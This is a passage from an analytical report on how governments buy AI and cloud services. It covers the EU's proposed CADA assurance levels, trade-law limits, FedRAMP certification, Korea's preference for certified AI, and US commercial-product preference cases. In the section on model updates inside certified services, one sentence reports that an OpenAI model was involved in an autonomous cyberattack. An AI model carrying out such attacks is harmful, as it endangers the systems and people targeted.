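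Level 2 conflicts with recital 48, which dismisses the "sovereign" versions that cloud companies have launched for European customers because foreign law still applies to them. A foreign-controlled provider can nevertheless qualify for level 2 by showing legal, technical and organisational measures against foreign access, disruption and the enforcement of foreign sanctions. An auditor who applied the recital literally would have to fail the "sovereign" products. Warso and Irion expect level 2 to leave room for arrangements with US hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which seems the likelier outcome because the provider picks the auditor. The audits could still be useful, since level 2 requires source-code audits of security-relevant software from non-EU manufacturers. The maker of a closed American product would therefore have to open part of its code to inspection.

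At level 3 the dispute is about "associated third countries". Once CADA is in force, the Commission could decide that providers controlled from a particular country may apply for level 3. Article 18 sets six conditions, including that the country has no means of compelling a provider to degrade or interrupt its service and does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. On the text the United States would struggle to qualify, and June's export-control order makes its case harder. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom look more likely to qualify, since the Commission consulted all three on its plans and each already holds the data-protection decision that article 18 requires. Warso and Irion point out that the Commission would be free to recognise a country after the act has passed, and they ask for a public consultation and a published assessment of every condition. They also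 think the Commission's job of keeping national decisions consistent exposes it to geopolitical pressure, and they would give that job to an independent board of national authorities.

Warso and Irion also find gaps in the protection of data. From level 2 upwards, nobody may use data "generated by using" the service to train an AI system that a non-EU company operates. They note that this does not expressly cover all customer data, such as the files a ministry uploads, or expressly stop a provider from training on customer data inside the EU. The annex on audit evidence goes further, suggesting that auditors ask for contract clauses that limit the use of data to delivering the service and rule out using it to improve models. But the annex is labelled indicative, so an auditor could accept less. Putting such a clause into the rule would close the gap.

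The levels do not cover hardware. A level 4 cloud could run entirely on American processors, and a government that restricted chip exports could still slow the cloud's growth. Warso and Irion would include critical hardware in the assessment. But American companies design most of the chips used for large AI models, so a strict hardware rule might leave no level 4 service suitable for AI.

### Buying an AI system instead of a cloud service

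The assurance levels bind a ministry only when it buys a cloud service, not when it installs a model on its own servers, and they cover the hosting but not the model. CADA would therefore have done little about an event like June's suspension. An American order stopped the models themselves, so even a European host with a level 3 certificate could have lost access to them along with everyone else.

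Level 4 may be an exception, because no company or state outside the EU may control the design, development or maintenance of the service's software components. If a model counts as a software component, this rule would keep American and Chinese models out of level 4 clouds. The definition that CADA borrows uses the term "computer code", which is a poor description of a model's file of learned numbers, so a provider could argue either way.

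For AI systems themselves, CADA relies on the award criterion for "Union added value". Buyers of innovative systems would score how far the bidder:

- strengthens the EU's digital supply chain, for example by using software or hardware designed or manufactured there;
- builds in technology developed in the EU, including models and the results of EU-funded research;
- innovates in ways that make supply more secure and help a European cloud and AI ecosystem;
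- delivers the service, where feasible, on computing hardware designed or manufactured in the EU.

Nothing on this list requires a bidder to publish anything about its model's training or to let the ministry test it.

Parliament may still change the proposal. On 11 November it presented a report on reducing the EU's dependence on foreign cloud and AI, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), and members said the act should also help Europe's technology industry grow and compete globally. That signals support for the Commission's aims, and perhaps for a stronger industrial push, but the full Parliament has yet to settle its position. IAPP's *The EU's proposed CADA*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that the act's substance and timetable could both change materially.

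### What trade agreements allow

The main limit on governments favouring their own suppliers is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose parties include the EU, the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Each party lists the public bodies and kinds of purchase that it opens, and the agreement applies to those above certain contract values. For these purchases, a party must treat the other parties' suppliers no worse than its own, and it may not disadvantage a locally established company because of foreign ownership. Its buyers also may not take account of "offsets", which are conditions that encourage local development, such as the use of domestic content.

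CADA's level 3 shuts out some companies established in the EU because of who controls them, so the Commission needs an exception. Recital 64 relies on the exception for measures necessary to protect "public morals, order or safety". To qualify, a measure must actually be necessary, must not discriminate arbitrarily and must not be disguised protection for domestic firms. A separate national security exception leaves more to a government's own judgement, but it covers only arms and purchases indispensable for national security or defence. It might cover a defence ministry's chatbot but is unlikely to cover a tax office's.

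This helps explain the public-order threshold that Warso and Irion want to remove. The threshold lets the EU defend each restriction as a response to an identified risk. Without it, the EU would have to explain why public order required keeping a foreign-owned company out of a museum's cloud contract. Their fallback, a broad definition of public order, has the same problem in a milder form. A better compromise may be to assess every activity, including the school authority's, for data sensitivity and foreign access, and to restrict foreign control only where that assessment finds a serious risk. The EU would then base its trade-law defence on evidence about the activity rather than its sector.

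The added-value points look harder to defend than the levels. Extra points for hardware manufactured in the EU come close to taking account of domestic content, and helping European industry is not a public-order purpose. The points carry little weight, but the ban on offsets has no exemption for small ones. The Commission maintains that CADA is fully consistent with the EU's international commitments. The United States could complain, though its own policy of buying American would make that awkward.

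M-25-22 avoids a direct conflict with US trade commitments by applying only as far as the law, including those commitments, allows. China applied to join the WTO Government Procurement Agreement in 2007 but has never become a member. Its 20% price preference therefore does not violate the agreement, and Chinese suppliers cannot claim equal treatment under the agreement in other countries. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Kolin* (2024) that bidders from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU cannot demand the same treatment as EU bidders.

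Trade law therefore mainly limits restrictions on American suppliers, on whom European governments depend most, and hardly limits restrictions on Chinese ones. CADA is also stricter towards Chinese suppliers. Even at level 1, a provider under foreign control must guarantee that its home country has no law requiring it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before they are known to have been exploited. The criterion names no country, but China has had such a law since 2021.

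## The case for preferring certified products

Supporters of certification want an expert body to examine each product once and public buyers to favour those that pass. A ministry cannot judge whether a system is safe by the model's licence or its developer's nationality, and testing a language model properly takes specialists, computing power and access to the developer, which a tax office or a town council rarely has.

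Sharing the examination also saves money. Suppose a hundred agencies want the same chatbot and a thorough examination costs 200,000. If each agency commissions its own, the total is 20 million. If one body does the examination and each agency spends 10,000 studying the results, the total is 1.2 million. The risk is that all hundred agencies end up with any fault the examiner misses.

A certifier can also withdraw a certificate if a supplier's standards fall, which warns every buyer. A ministry that relies on its own tests from last year may never hear of the problem.

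### How a service gets through FedRAMP

The United States has run a programme of this kind since 2011. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), now part of the General Services Administration, vets the security of commercial cloud services for federal agencies. Most commercial chatbots are cloud services, so they go through it. The White House budget office requires agencies to use FedRAMP, which makes it closer to a minimum requirement than a preference. However, Congress's audit office, GAO, found in 2024 that nine agencies were using services outside it.

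On the older route, Rev5, a supplier must first find a federal agency willing to sponsor it. It then hires an accredited assessor to test the service against a long list of security controls. The sponsoring agency reviews the results and decides whether to authorise the service for its own use. FedRAMP then reviews the file and lists the service in a public marketplace, and other agencies can reuse the file.

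FedRAMP authorisation takes 12 to 18 months or more even for large companies, according to *FedRAMP 20x* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software. In July 2025 FedRAMP acknowledged that, as of a year earlier, it had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years and had more than 75 waiting for review. The cost is less certain. GAO's *Cloud Procurement Practices* reports that nearly all the agencies with figures put it between $69,000 and $400,000, while two small suppliers spent between $367,000 and $3 million on upgrading their infrastructure. One reason the estimates vary so widely is that the budget office had not told agencies which costs to count.

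The faster route, FedRAMP 20x, needs no sponsor. The FedRAMP (2026) rules set out what a supplier must do for Class C, which replaces the old "moderate" level:

1. List the service in the FedRAMP marketplace.
2. Set up automated checks of its security, with at least two methods for each of FedRAMP's "key security indicators".
3. Hire a recognised assessor, who must have completed an independent assessment within the previous three months.
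4. Apply in its own name, with a file that reflects the state of the service within the past seven days.
5. After certification, keep reporting on the service and notify customers of significant changes.

FedRAMP (2026) opened applications for this class on 31 August, and Fitzgerald reports that it granted the first certificate under the full rules to the AI company Perplexity on 29 October. Those two months do not include the time Perplexity spent preparing. GAO thinks automation could lower the cost of certification but gives no figure for the new route.

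In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritizing chatbots for federal workers' everyday use. To qualify, a supplier had to keep customers' data separate, show demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers, sell through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. None of the criteria covered the quality or safety of the chatbot's answers. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service prioritized, and in April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the product had reached FedRAMP's moderate level.

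FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) cover staff training, access rights, logging, incident recovery and supply-chain risks, among other things. A ministry that gives citizens' files to a chatbot needs all of these protections. But a supplier could meet the indicators with a chatbot that gives wrong or biased answers, because the indicators concern the service around the model.

### South Korea's preference for certified AI

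South Korea has a purchasing preference written specifically for AI. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines "high-impact" AI. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, lists areas that include student assessment and decisions needed for providing public services. When state bodies want to use such AI, article 30 requires them to give priority consideration to products that have been verified or certified for safety and trustworthiness. Article 35 gives the same priority to products whose supplier has assessed their impact on people's fundamental rights. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also describes this second provision.

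The category would cover a chatbot that checks whether applicants qualify for a benefit, but probably not one that drafts letters. The act therefore focuses on the uses where mistakes do the most harm, and it avoids disputes over what counts as source code or a domestic product.

The weakness is that the act does not rank the two qualifications, though they are very different kinds of evidence. A certificate depends on an outside examiner, but a supplier can carry out an impact assessment itself. The act also attaches no percentage or number of points to "priority consideration," so an agency could consider the certified product first and still buy another.

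Other parts of the act encourage state bodies to buy AI products, certified or not. Asia Business Daily reports that state bodies should give priority consideration to AI products whenever they buy goods or services for their work, and that officials are not liable for resulting losses unless they acted with intent or gross negligence. An official who buys an uncertified system therefore runs little personal risk.

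### What other certificates examine

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, grants the SecNumCloud qualification for cloud hosting. According to LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, an April 2026 decree requires the French state to host certain sensitive data on qualified services. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes what ANSSI examines, including who the administrators are and where they work, how the provider uses subcontractors, and whether customers can get their data back. The service must also be protected against foreign laws, which CADA's assurance levels address too. Qualified providers undergo annual audits and a full review every three years.

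None of this concerns a model that runs on the qualified servers. The French provider Cloud Temple offers language models on its SecNumCloud platform, and its chief executive says the company ensures these models are ["both powerful and perfectly secure"](Cloud Temple).

 The qualification supports that claim for the servers and the people who run them, but not for how the models behave.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how a company manages AI. An auditor checks whether the company assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses the effects of its systems, keeps records and corrects problems. The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on harmful answers, so two companies can hold the same certificate and sell models of very different quality. Each company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a buyer should check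 that the product on offer is included.

The EU AI Act comes closer to examining the system itself. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who receives welfare benefits, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and to allow human oversight. Under article 40, authorities must presume that a system meets these requirements if it follows the relevant harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has officially recognised). The presumption covers only the requirements the standards address, and the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. As in Korea, the ministry's letter-drafting chatbot would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

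| Scheme | What it mainly examines | Who examines it | Effect on a public purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP 20x | Hosting and security processes | An assessor the supplier pays, then FedRAMP | US agencies must use the programme |
| SecNumCloud | Hosting, staff and exposure to foreign law | An assessment centre, then ANSSI | Required for certain sensitive state data |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company processes | A certification body the company pays | None unless the buyer asks for it |
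| EU AI Act, art. 40 | The system's accuracy and robustness, and company processes | Usually the supplier | Eases proof of compliance for high-risk systems |
| Korean AI Basic Act | Safety and trustworthiness, or effects on rights | A certifier, or the supplier | Priority consideration for high-impact AI |

### A new model inside a certified service

Suppose a US agency uses ChatGPT Enterprise. When OpenAI announced the service's moderate authorisation in April 2026, the available models included GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to the service in August. One of those models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack weeks earlier.

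The certificate still holds after such a change. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) lets suppliers classify their own changes. It lists "adding models to existing approved AI services" as an example of an "adaptive" change, provided that federal data does not reach new services. The supplier must notify customers within ten business days after finishing an adaptive change, so an agency's staff could use a new model for two weeks before the agency hears about it. A "transformative" change, such as a new feature that trains on federal data, requires at least 30 business days' notice before work starts. The classification depends largely on what happens to the data, so a model that behaves very differently from its predecessor can count as an adaptive change if it runs in the same place.

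These rules do not bind existing 20x services until January 2027, but OpenAI had already said in April that it would add features through change notifications. A notice must include the reason for the change, its impact on customers, an analysis of its business or security impact, and any new risks the supplier has identified. It does not have to include the results of tests on the model's answers. FedRAMP can require advance approval of a change only under a corrective action plan or a similar agreement.

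The certificate remains valid after the release of GPT-5.6 because it never covered how the model behaves, and nobody had to examine GPT-5.5's behaviour to issue it.

The EU AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems. If a change to a system, such as a model update, affects compliance, the maker must assess the system again unless it planned for the change in the original assessment.

FedRAMP's reply is partly that critics misunderstand its role. *What's Changing in 2026* explains that the programme replaced the word "authorisation" with "certification" because too many people took the old term to mean a blanket acceptance of risk across the government. An earlier draft, the *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework*, says that FedRAMP helps to protect the data, while agencies evaluate AI products against a much broader set of criteria.

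FedRAMP also defended its speed in February 2026, writing that change notifications let the government use the latest capabilities without undue delay, and that suppliers must still manage changes strictly and communicate them carefully. This is a fair point, because agencies would be using models more than a year out of date if reviewing each new model took as long as it used to.

The first reply is accurate, but it removes much of the argument for certification. That argument assumed that agencies cannot examine a model themselves, and FedRAMP leaves that examination to them. The GSA clause partly fills the gap by requiring contractors to report changes that materially weaken guardrails or accuracy, but the agency would still need someone who could judge the report.

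### Small suppliers and paid assessors

Certification costs about the same whether a supplier has many customers or few. A company that spends $400,000 on it and sells to a hundred agencies has to recover $4,000 from each, while a newcomer with two has to recover $200,000 from each. GAO found that officials at 11 agencies could not buy a cloud service, or faced significant delays, because the supplier could not or would not go through FedRAMP. At the housing department, a certified supplier gave up its certificate in the middle of a purchase because it cost too much to keep, and the department had to start again.

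Governments can reduce the burden of certification. FedRAMP's new entry level, Class A, accepts a common commercial security audit, and a supplier has 12 months after gaining its first federal customer to begin moving to a higher class. South Korea's government plans to help pay for testing, certification and impact assessments, according to Asia Business Daily. Subsidies do less for an open-weight model that nobody sells, because it has no supplier to apply for a certificate. Unless an integrator applies instead, a preference for certified AI works against a preference for open models.

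Suppliers usually pay the firms that assess them, which gives an assessor a reason not to upset its client. The investigative newsroom ProPublica examined this arrangement for GCC High, a Microsoft cloud suite for sensitive government data. A former FedRAMP reviewer said the two assessors Microsoft hired, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted that they could barely get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. GSA says the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. But FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence what they would not put in official reports, which would have been unnecessary if assessors were reliably frank in those reports.

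The same case gives reason to doubt that a certifier would readily withdraw a certificate. FedRAMP's reviewers wrote in 2024 that they lacked confidence in assessing GCC High's overall security. FedRAMP still authorised it that December, with conditions, largely because agencies had adopted it during a review that lasted nearly five years. GCC High may be an extreme example, since people familiar with the product blamed Microsoft's decades-old code for much of the difficulty. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation. Even so, a certificate for a chatbot that hundreds of thousands of officials use every day would be at least as hard to refuse or withdraw. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget.

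France limits assessors' discretion by requiring them to use a method set by ANSSI, its national cybersecurity agency, when they evaluate cloud services for the agency's SecNumCloud qualification. LSTI, one of the assessment centres, previously used its own method and says ANSSI's takes more audit time. A government could go further by collecting the fee from the supplier and choosing the assessor itself, so that the supplier could not pick a lenient firm.

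## The case for open competition and commercial products

A ministry that favours open, domestic or certified products will sometimes pass over the bid it would otherwise have chosen. Many companies that sell to governments think public bodies lose more from such preferences than they gain. They want buyers to describe the job, let every capable supplier bid and take the best offer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an American association of firms that sell commercial goods and services to federal agencies, argue for versions of this view, and the data-analysis company Palantir has argued for it in court. All of them have a commercial interest in government contracts, as do CNLL's members on the other side of the debate.

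### What a preference costs the buyer

A preference can raise the price even when it doesn't change the winner. In the chatbot example, suppose supplier B could profitably sell for 98. On equal terms, B has to bid 98 or 99 to beat A's bid of 100. If the law takes 20% off B's price for the comparison, B can bid 120, which counts as 96, and the ministry pays over 20 more for the same product.

A price preference can sometimes lower prices instead. If A expects B to bid 110, A has to bid below 88 to win, and it may decide to do so. An exclusion creates no such pressure because it removes A from the competition. On price, the industry's argument is stronger against exclusions than against price preferences.

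Outright exclusions also remove products regardless of quality. A European ministry that shuts out American suppliers, for example, may end up with a chatbot that makes more mistakes in citizens' files. The quality gap between excluded and permitted products changes with every new model, so a law that sets the trade-off between quality and supplier preference years in advance will probably get it wrong for some models.

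Other governments can retaliate against a preference law, for example by closing their own public contracts to firms from the country that passed it. European software companies that sell to American agencies could lose that business if their own governments adopted such a law. The loss is hard to estimate in advance, and it would fall on exporters who gain nothing from the preference.

Rules about technology also go out of date quickly. GSA's June draft of its AI clause exempted language models embedded in a "common commercial product". *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from a trade group for small technology firms, pointed out that ChatGPT might soon count as one. The best-known chatbot would then be exempt, while a small firm's specialised health model would still be covered. Under GSA's final version, coverage depends instead on whether the language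 model is a material feature of the product. GSA could make that change in four months because it was still drafting, but a legislature might need years.

### CCIA's case against CADA

CCIA's European office criticised the EU Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on the day the Commission proposed it. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters (2026) presents the association's case that the act would exclude trusted suppliers because of where they are headquartered and how they are organised, leaving users fewer products to choose from. Because each member state would assess its own activities, CCIA expects discrimination "in 27 different ways". It also says that no major technology-producing nation, the EU included, meets the conditions for "associated" countries, and it fears that article 31 could extend the rules to private companies such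 as banks and energy firms.

CCIA overstates its claim that no international provider could satisfy the framework. That is close to the truth for levels 3 and 4, but levels 1 and 2 are open to foreign-controlled companies. The worry about fragmentation is fairer. Unless the Commission stepped in, two states could put the same activity at different levels, so a provider might be allowed to host tax records in one country but not in its neighbour. CCIA does not say which conditions the EU itself would fail.

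The Commission defends the scheme as proportionate and compatible with the EU's trade commitments. It also points out that foreign laws apply to a company wherever its servers are. CCIA proposes replacing exclusions based on origin with "verifiable technical security criteria". An auditor can verify that a provider encrypts files, logs access and repairs faults, but no technical test can establish that the provider could refuse an order from its own government. June's export-control order cut off Anthropic's customers regardless of how well the company had secured its servers.

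CCIA could reasonably reply to the concern about continuity, though it does not do so here, that a ministry could guard against a cut-off by keeping a second supplier from another country on contract. This would leave the American product in the competition. However, a second supplier would not stop a foreign court from demanding data that the first one holds.

### The American preference for commercial products

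The advocates of open competition have a preference law of their own. Since 1994 the US Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act has told agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable" instead of paying a contractor to develop something new. The Federal Circuit's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), a ruling by the appeals court for federal contract disputes, sets out the main steps. An agency must:

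1. describe its needs as functions or performance, so that sellers of existing products can compete;
2. research the market before it writes new specifications or invites bids for a larger contract;
3. use that research to determine whether a commercial product meets the need, would meet it after modification, or would meet it if the agency relaxed the need to a reasonable extent.

The law also applies after the award. Agencies must require their main contractors to use commercial components where practicable, and on large defence contracts they must make sure the contractor researches the market too.

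A product is commercial if it is of a type that private organisations or the general public ordinarily use, and its maker has sold, licensed or offered it to the public. Minor changes for government customers do not disqualify it. An off-the-shelf chatbot meets this definition, but a model that a contractor trains from scratch for an intelligence agency does not. Foreign chatbots and open-source programs can also qualify, because the definition does not depend on nationality or licence.

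Congress wanted to end slow and expensive custom projects. In a *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* for the AI company Percipient, Clement, Hume and Kaplan (2025) also argue that a main contractor has a financial reason to prefer its own development project, because the agency pays it for the work. Two executive orders in April 2025 pressed agencies to buy commercial products.

Favoring commercial products is still a preference, and it disadvantages firms that build to order. It also works against one aim of open-source advocates. Swiss and Italian duties to publish code cover software that the state commissions, so an administration that buys more ready-made products has less code to publish.

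For years, agencies often ignored the duty to prefer commercial products. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2018) observed that they kept making non-commercial purchases even when the market already had a solution, and that the compliance burden on commercial purchases had multiplied since 1994.

### Palantir v. United States

In 2014 the US Army began planning a replacement for its main system for processing battlefield intelligence. A market study it commissioned from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, recommended starting with two commercial components. A second Army analysis, in July 2015, also favoured a mixture of commercial and custom software. Palantir repeatedly told the Army that its Gotham platform, which the Marine Corps already used, could do much of the job.

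That same month the Army concluded that it could not buy the system as a commercial product. It named three features that the market supposedly lacked and gave no analysis. In December it invited bids for a single contractor to develop the system, with the government reimbursing the contractor's costs.

GAO, which audits agencies and also hears complaints about federal tenders, rejected Palantir's protest in May 2016. The Court of Federal Claims disagreed that November in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016) and barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had complied with the 1994 law. The Federal Circuit affirmed in September 2018, holding that the Army had never rationally determined whether a commercial product could meet its needs, with or without changes. The law does not require an agency to document that determination, but a court must be able to follow the agency's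 reasoning from the record, and the Army had dismissed commercial products "in a conclusory fashion".

Federal News Network noted that the judges ordered the Army only to consider commercial products seriously, not to buy from Palantir. The Army then tested commercial alternatives and chose Palantir's in 2019. The preference therefore required the Army to justify its decision, and it changed the purchase because two courts examined that justification. It is less clear whether the preference changed agencies' habits more widely. The procurement scholar Steven Schooner wrote in *Commercial Products and Services* that the ruling appeared to give an old requirement new urgency, but he also asked in the title whether it was "much ado about nothing".

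### Percipient.ai v. United States

The second case directly concerned AI, and the dispute was over who may sue. In 2020 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, sought one contractor to build both a data repository and a computer-vision system, meaning AI that interprets images. Percipient sold a computer-vision product called Mirage but could not build the repository, so it did not bid. In January 2021 the agency chose CACI, whose contract required it to use commercial products where practicable.

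Percipient sued two years later, alleging that the agency had let CACI develop its own computer vision without the market research that the law requires. Clement and colleagues quote an agency evaluation which found that Mirage met all of its "analytic transformation requirements". But according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025), CACI did evaluate Mirage and found it inferior to technology the agency already used. No court settled the parties' disagreement, because the case ended on whether Percipient could sue at all.

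A three-judge panel of the Federal Circuit ruled in 2024 that Percipient.ai could sue over an alleged violation of procurement law even though it had not bid on the contract. The full court vacated that decision and ruled 7–4 in August 2025 that only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract may bring such a claim. The majority gave "interested party" in the 1996 law on bid disputes the meaning Congress had given it in an earlier procurement law. The dissenters would have allowed claims from anyone with a direct economic interest in the alleged violation. On 12 January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*.

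Percipient had support from other sellers of commercial technology. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025) filed a brief with the data company Snowflake and others, and the software firm Govini (2025) warned that suppliers like itself could no longer challenge wasteful development under existing contracts. Clement and colleagues argue that, under the ruling, agencies can avoid the law by postponing the choice between buying and building until after the award, when the excluded supplier can't sue.

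The Department of Justice replied that the duty still binds agencies and bidders can still enforce it, as Palantir did. Percipient could have challenged the decision to combine the two jobs in one tender, or bid jointly with a firm able to build the repository. The department also warned that the broader reading would let rivals sue over other obligations under an existing contract, including the preference for domestic supplies.

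Agencies usually get a language model as a component that an integrator picks, sometimes after the contract is awarded. A developer that did not bid on the contract now has little recourse if the integrator ignores its model. So once the contract is running, American rules directing contractors to prefer commercial or domestic components depend mostly on the agency's willingness to enforce them.

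### Inspection rights under commercial terms

An agency that buys a commercial product also tends to buy it on commercial terms. According to GAO, this is by design, because the 1994 law lets agencies use terms closer to those of the ordinary marketplace. Congress counted less "expensive product testing" among the benefits. Less testing makes sense for a word processor, since millions of customers have already found most of its faults. It makes less sense for a chatbot in a benefits office, because private customers have not tried it on that office's rules and the supplier may replace the model next month.

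GSA's draft clause required audit logs, limits on human access to data, and monitoring for bias. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that contractors depend on model providers for all of these, and that providers' standard terms can preclude such obligations. It added that providers typically do not tell customers whether they have configured a model to comply with foreign laws. The Coalition offered these objections as reasons to soften the clause, but they also fairly describe what an agency gives up by accepting the standard terms unchanged.

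An agency could include testing by its own staff in its requirements, which would rule out a chatbot whose supplier refuses. But under the 1994 law, it also matters whether the agency could reasonably relax its needs to fit what is on sale, and a supplier might argue that the agency could reasonably drop the testing requirement. It is unclear how a court would respond. The argument would be weakest for uses such as benefit decisions, where a mistake does serious harm.

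### Objections to the GSA drafts

GSA had received more than 75 comments on its June draft by the August deadline, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to make a rule for the whole government and that the clause was incompatible with customary practice in the commercial AI market. Palantir had previously used the commercial preference to overturn an Army tender, and was now using the same principle to challenge contract terms.

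Palantir, whose platform runs models from other developers, also called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider to the rule's standards for models it does not control. Nvidia worried that the duties could instead fall on publishers of open-weight models who never see government data.

Palantir is right that it can't retrain another company's model, but it decides which models to offer, and it can test them, switch them off and negotiate terms with their developers. The agency often has no contract with the developer, so if the platform provider has no responsibility for the models, the agency may have nobody to hold to account. A sensible rule would make the provider responsible for choosing and supervising models, without making it guarantee every answer.

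The Coalition proposed a different limit, under which contractors would not be liable when a model provider refused to change its standard terms, disclose proprietary information or otherwise cooperate. That would protect an integrator from liability for promises it can't keep, but it would also let a provider cancel the government's rights by refusing to cooperate.

ACT focused on tests that GSA could keep secret. Under the June draft, the government could assess a model without disclosing its methods until it moved to terminate the contract. The draft also guaranteed contractors no minimum time for repairs and let the government charge them for decommissioning. ACT expects companies to raise their prices to cover the risk and small firms not to bid. It gives no figures, but the risk would be greater for a firm with one government contract than for one with hundreds.

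GSA conceded part of this in the final clause. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor must use best efforts to check its subcontractors, and it can use their written assurances and its own records to show compliance. This is close to the division of responsibility Palantir's objection calls for. GSA also cut most of the "unbiased AI principles", which ACT had said virtually every model would breach because every developer selects training data. The clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, and contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours.

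A GSA spokesperson said the changes would improve "commercial workability". Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but still found areas that could keep technology companies out of the public market.

### Conditions the industry accepts

These groups would accept some conditions. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement would let GSA's clause override commercial terms on the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. ACT would scale the duties to the amount and sensitivity of the data and have contractors assess risks using a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. CCIA's technical criteria also concern security.

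ACT comes closest to accepting tests of the answers themselves. It concedes that publishing the exact tests would let companies train models to pass them, and asks only for an outline of objective benchmarks when the parties sign, plus time to correct failures. But it wants that outline to be "immutable", even though the supplier could still change the model. A fairer version would hold constant the qualities the government measures and the time allowed for repairs, and let the agency write new questions whenever the model changes.

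## Do preference laws change which AI governments use?

Supporters and opponents of preference laws both assume that these laws change what officials buy. Researchers have mostly studied this for ordinary software and have usually measured something other than purchases. The evidence on AI comes mainly from interviews with city officials and from deals that suppliers offer governments.

### What followed France's 2012 circular

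In September 2012 the French prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, signed a circular telling every ministry to consider open-source alternatives when buying new software or making major changes to an old application. *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle, 2019) used this sudden change to estimate how such a policy affects a country's software industry.

Nagle counted contributions to open-source projects on GitHub, the main website where programmers share code, from 2009 to 2016. A contribution is a saved change to a program, often one line long. Nagle measured how much monthly contributions from France rose after the circular, then subtracted the rise in 20 other European countries over the same period. The lowest estimate was about 50,000 extra French contributions a month, or 599,000 a year. Before the circular, French users had averaged fewer than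 21,000 a month.

GitHub was growing quickly everywhere, and a large country gains more contributions than a small one growing at the same rate. Nagle therefore also compared France with a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of other countries whose contributions had matched France's almost exactly before the circular. The real France had more contributions in most months afterwards. A month before the French circular, Italy's parliament had required officials to compare open-source and proprietary software, but they largely ignored the law. Nagle found no measurable rise in Italian contributions, so a general European trend is a less likely explanation for the French rise.

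Nagle also estimates that the circular raised the number of new IT start-ups in France by 9% to 18% a year, or 23 to 42 companies on top of the 229 founded in 2012. This estimate is much less reliable. It assumes that the circular created companies by drawing in new open-source contributors, at a rate of one company for every 21 to 38 contributors. The same method implies that each new contributor led to between 48 and 102 new IT jobs, which is hard to believe even if, as Nagle argues, GitHub captures only a small part of the new open-source activity. Other factors probably helped French technology companies in those years, possibly including French Tech, a programme to promote start-ups that the state launched in 2013.

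The bigger limitation is that Nagle measured what programmers in France wrote, not what ministries bought. Ministries could have renewed the same proprietary licences every year while the publicity around the circular drew programmers towards open source. Nagle cites reports that Italian officials ignored their law but has no comparable record of what French officials did. IPA (2025), Japan's agency for promoting information technology, found that several governments, including France's, published more of their own code around the time they adopted open-source policies. This is also evidence about writing software rather than buying it, and the timing doesn't prove that the policies caused the increase.

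### Compliance in Italy and Germany

The Italian province of Bolzano skipped the required comparison when it chose Windows for its schools. The schools had used FUSS, a free system based on Linux, since 2005, and the province announced the move in November 2019. *Determinazione N. 260/2020*, by Italy's digital agency, AgID, records the complaints that followed. The province had earlier argued that the duty to compare did not cover teaching software, only administrative software, but when AgID asked for an explanation in 2020, the province claimed to have complied. Its reasons were that Windows worked with the schools' equipment and teaching materials, that Microsoft had about 90% of the PC market, and that technicians who knew FUSS were hard to find.

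The agency's digital ombudsman upheld the complaints. In April 2021, 14 months after the first complaint, the ombudsman invited the province to fix the problem. By then the province's German-language school department had awarded a contract for Microsoft licences for 2021 to 2023. One case isn't enough to establish how often Italian administrations skip the comparison, but it suggests that they face few consequences when they do.

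Bolzano's reasons would also have been hard to overcome in a proper comparison. Under the official guidelines, set out in Docs Italia's *Description of macro-phases*, a buyer must first identify its needs, then look at open-source software and programs that other public bodies own. It may turn to proprietary products if neither meets its needs at least to a large extent. This test is easier to pass than equivalence, and it gives Italian buyers an answer to the question that troubled the reviewers of CADA. But if a buyer lists compatibility with everything it already uses among its needs, the present supplier will usually win. A ministry choosing a chatbot could get the same result by asking for one that works inside its existing office software.

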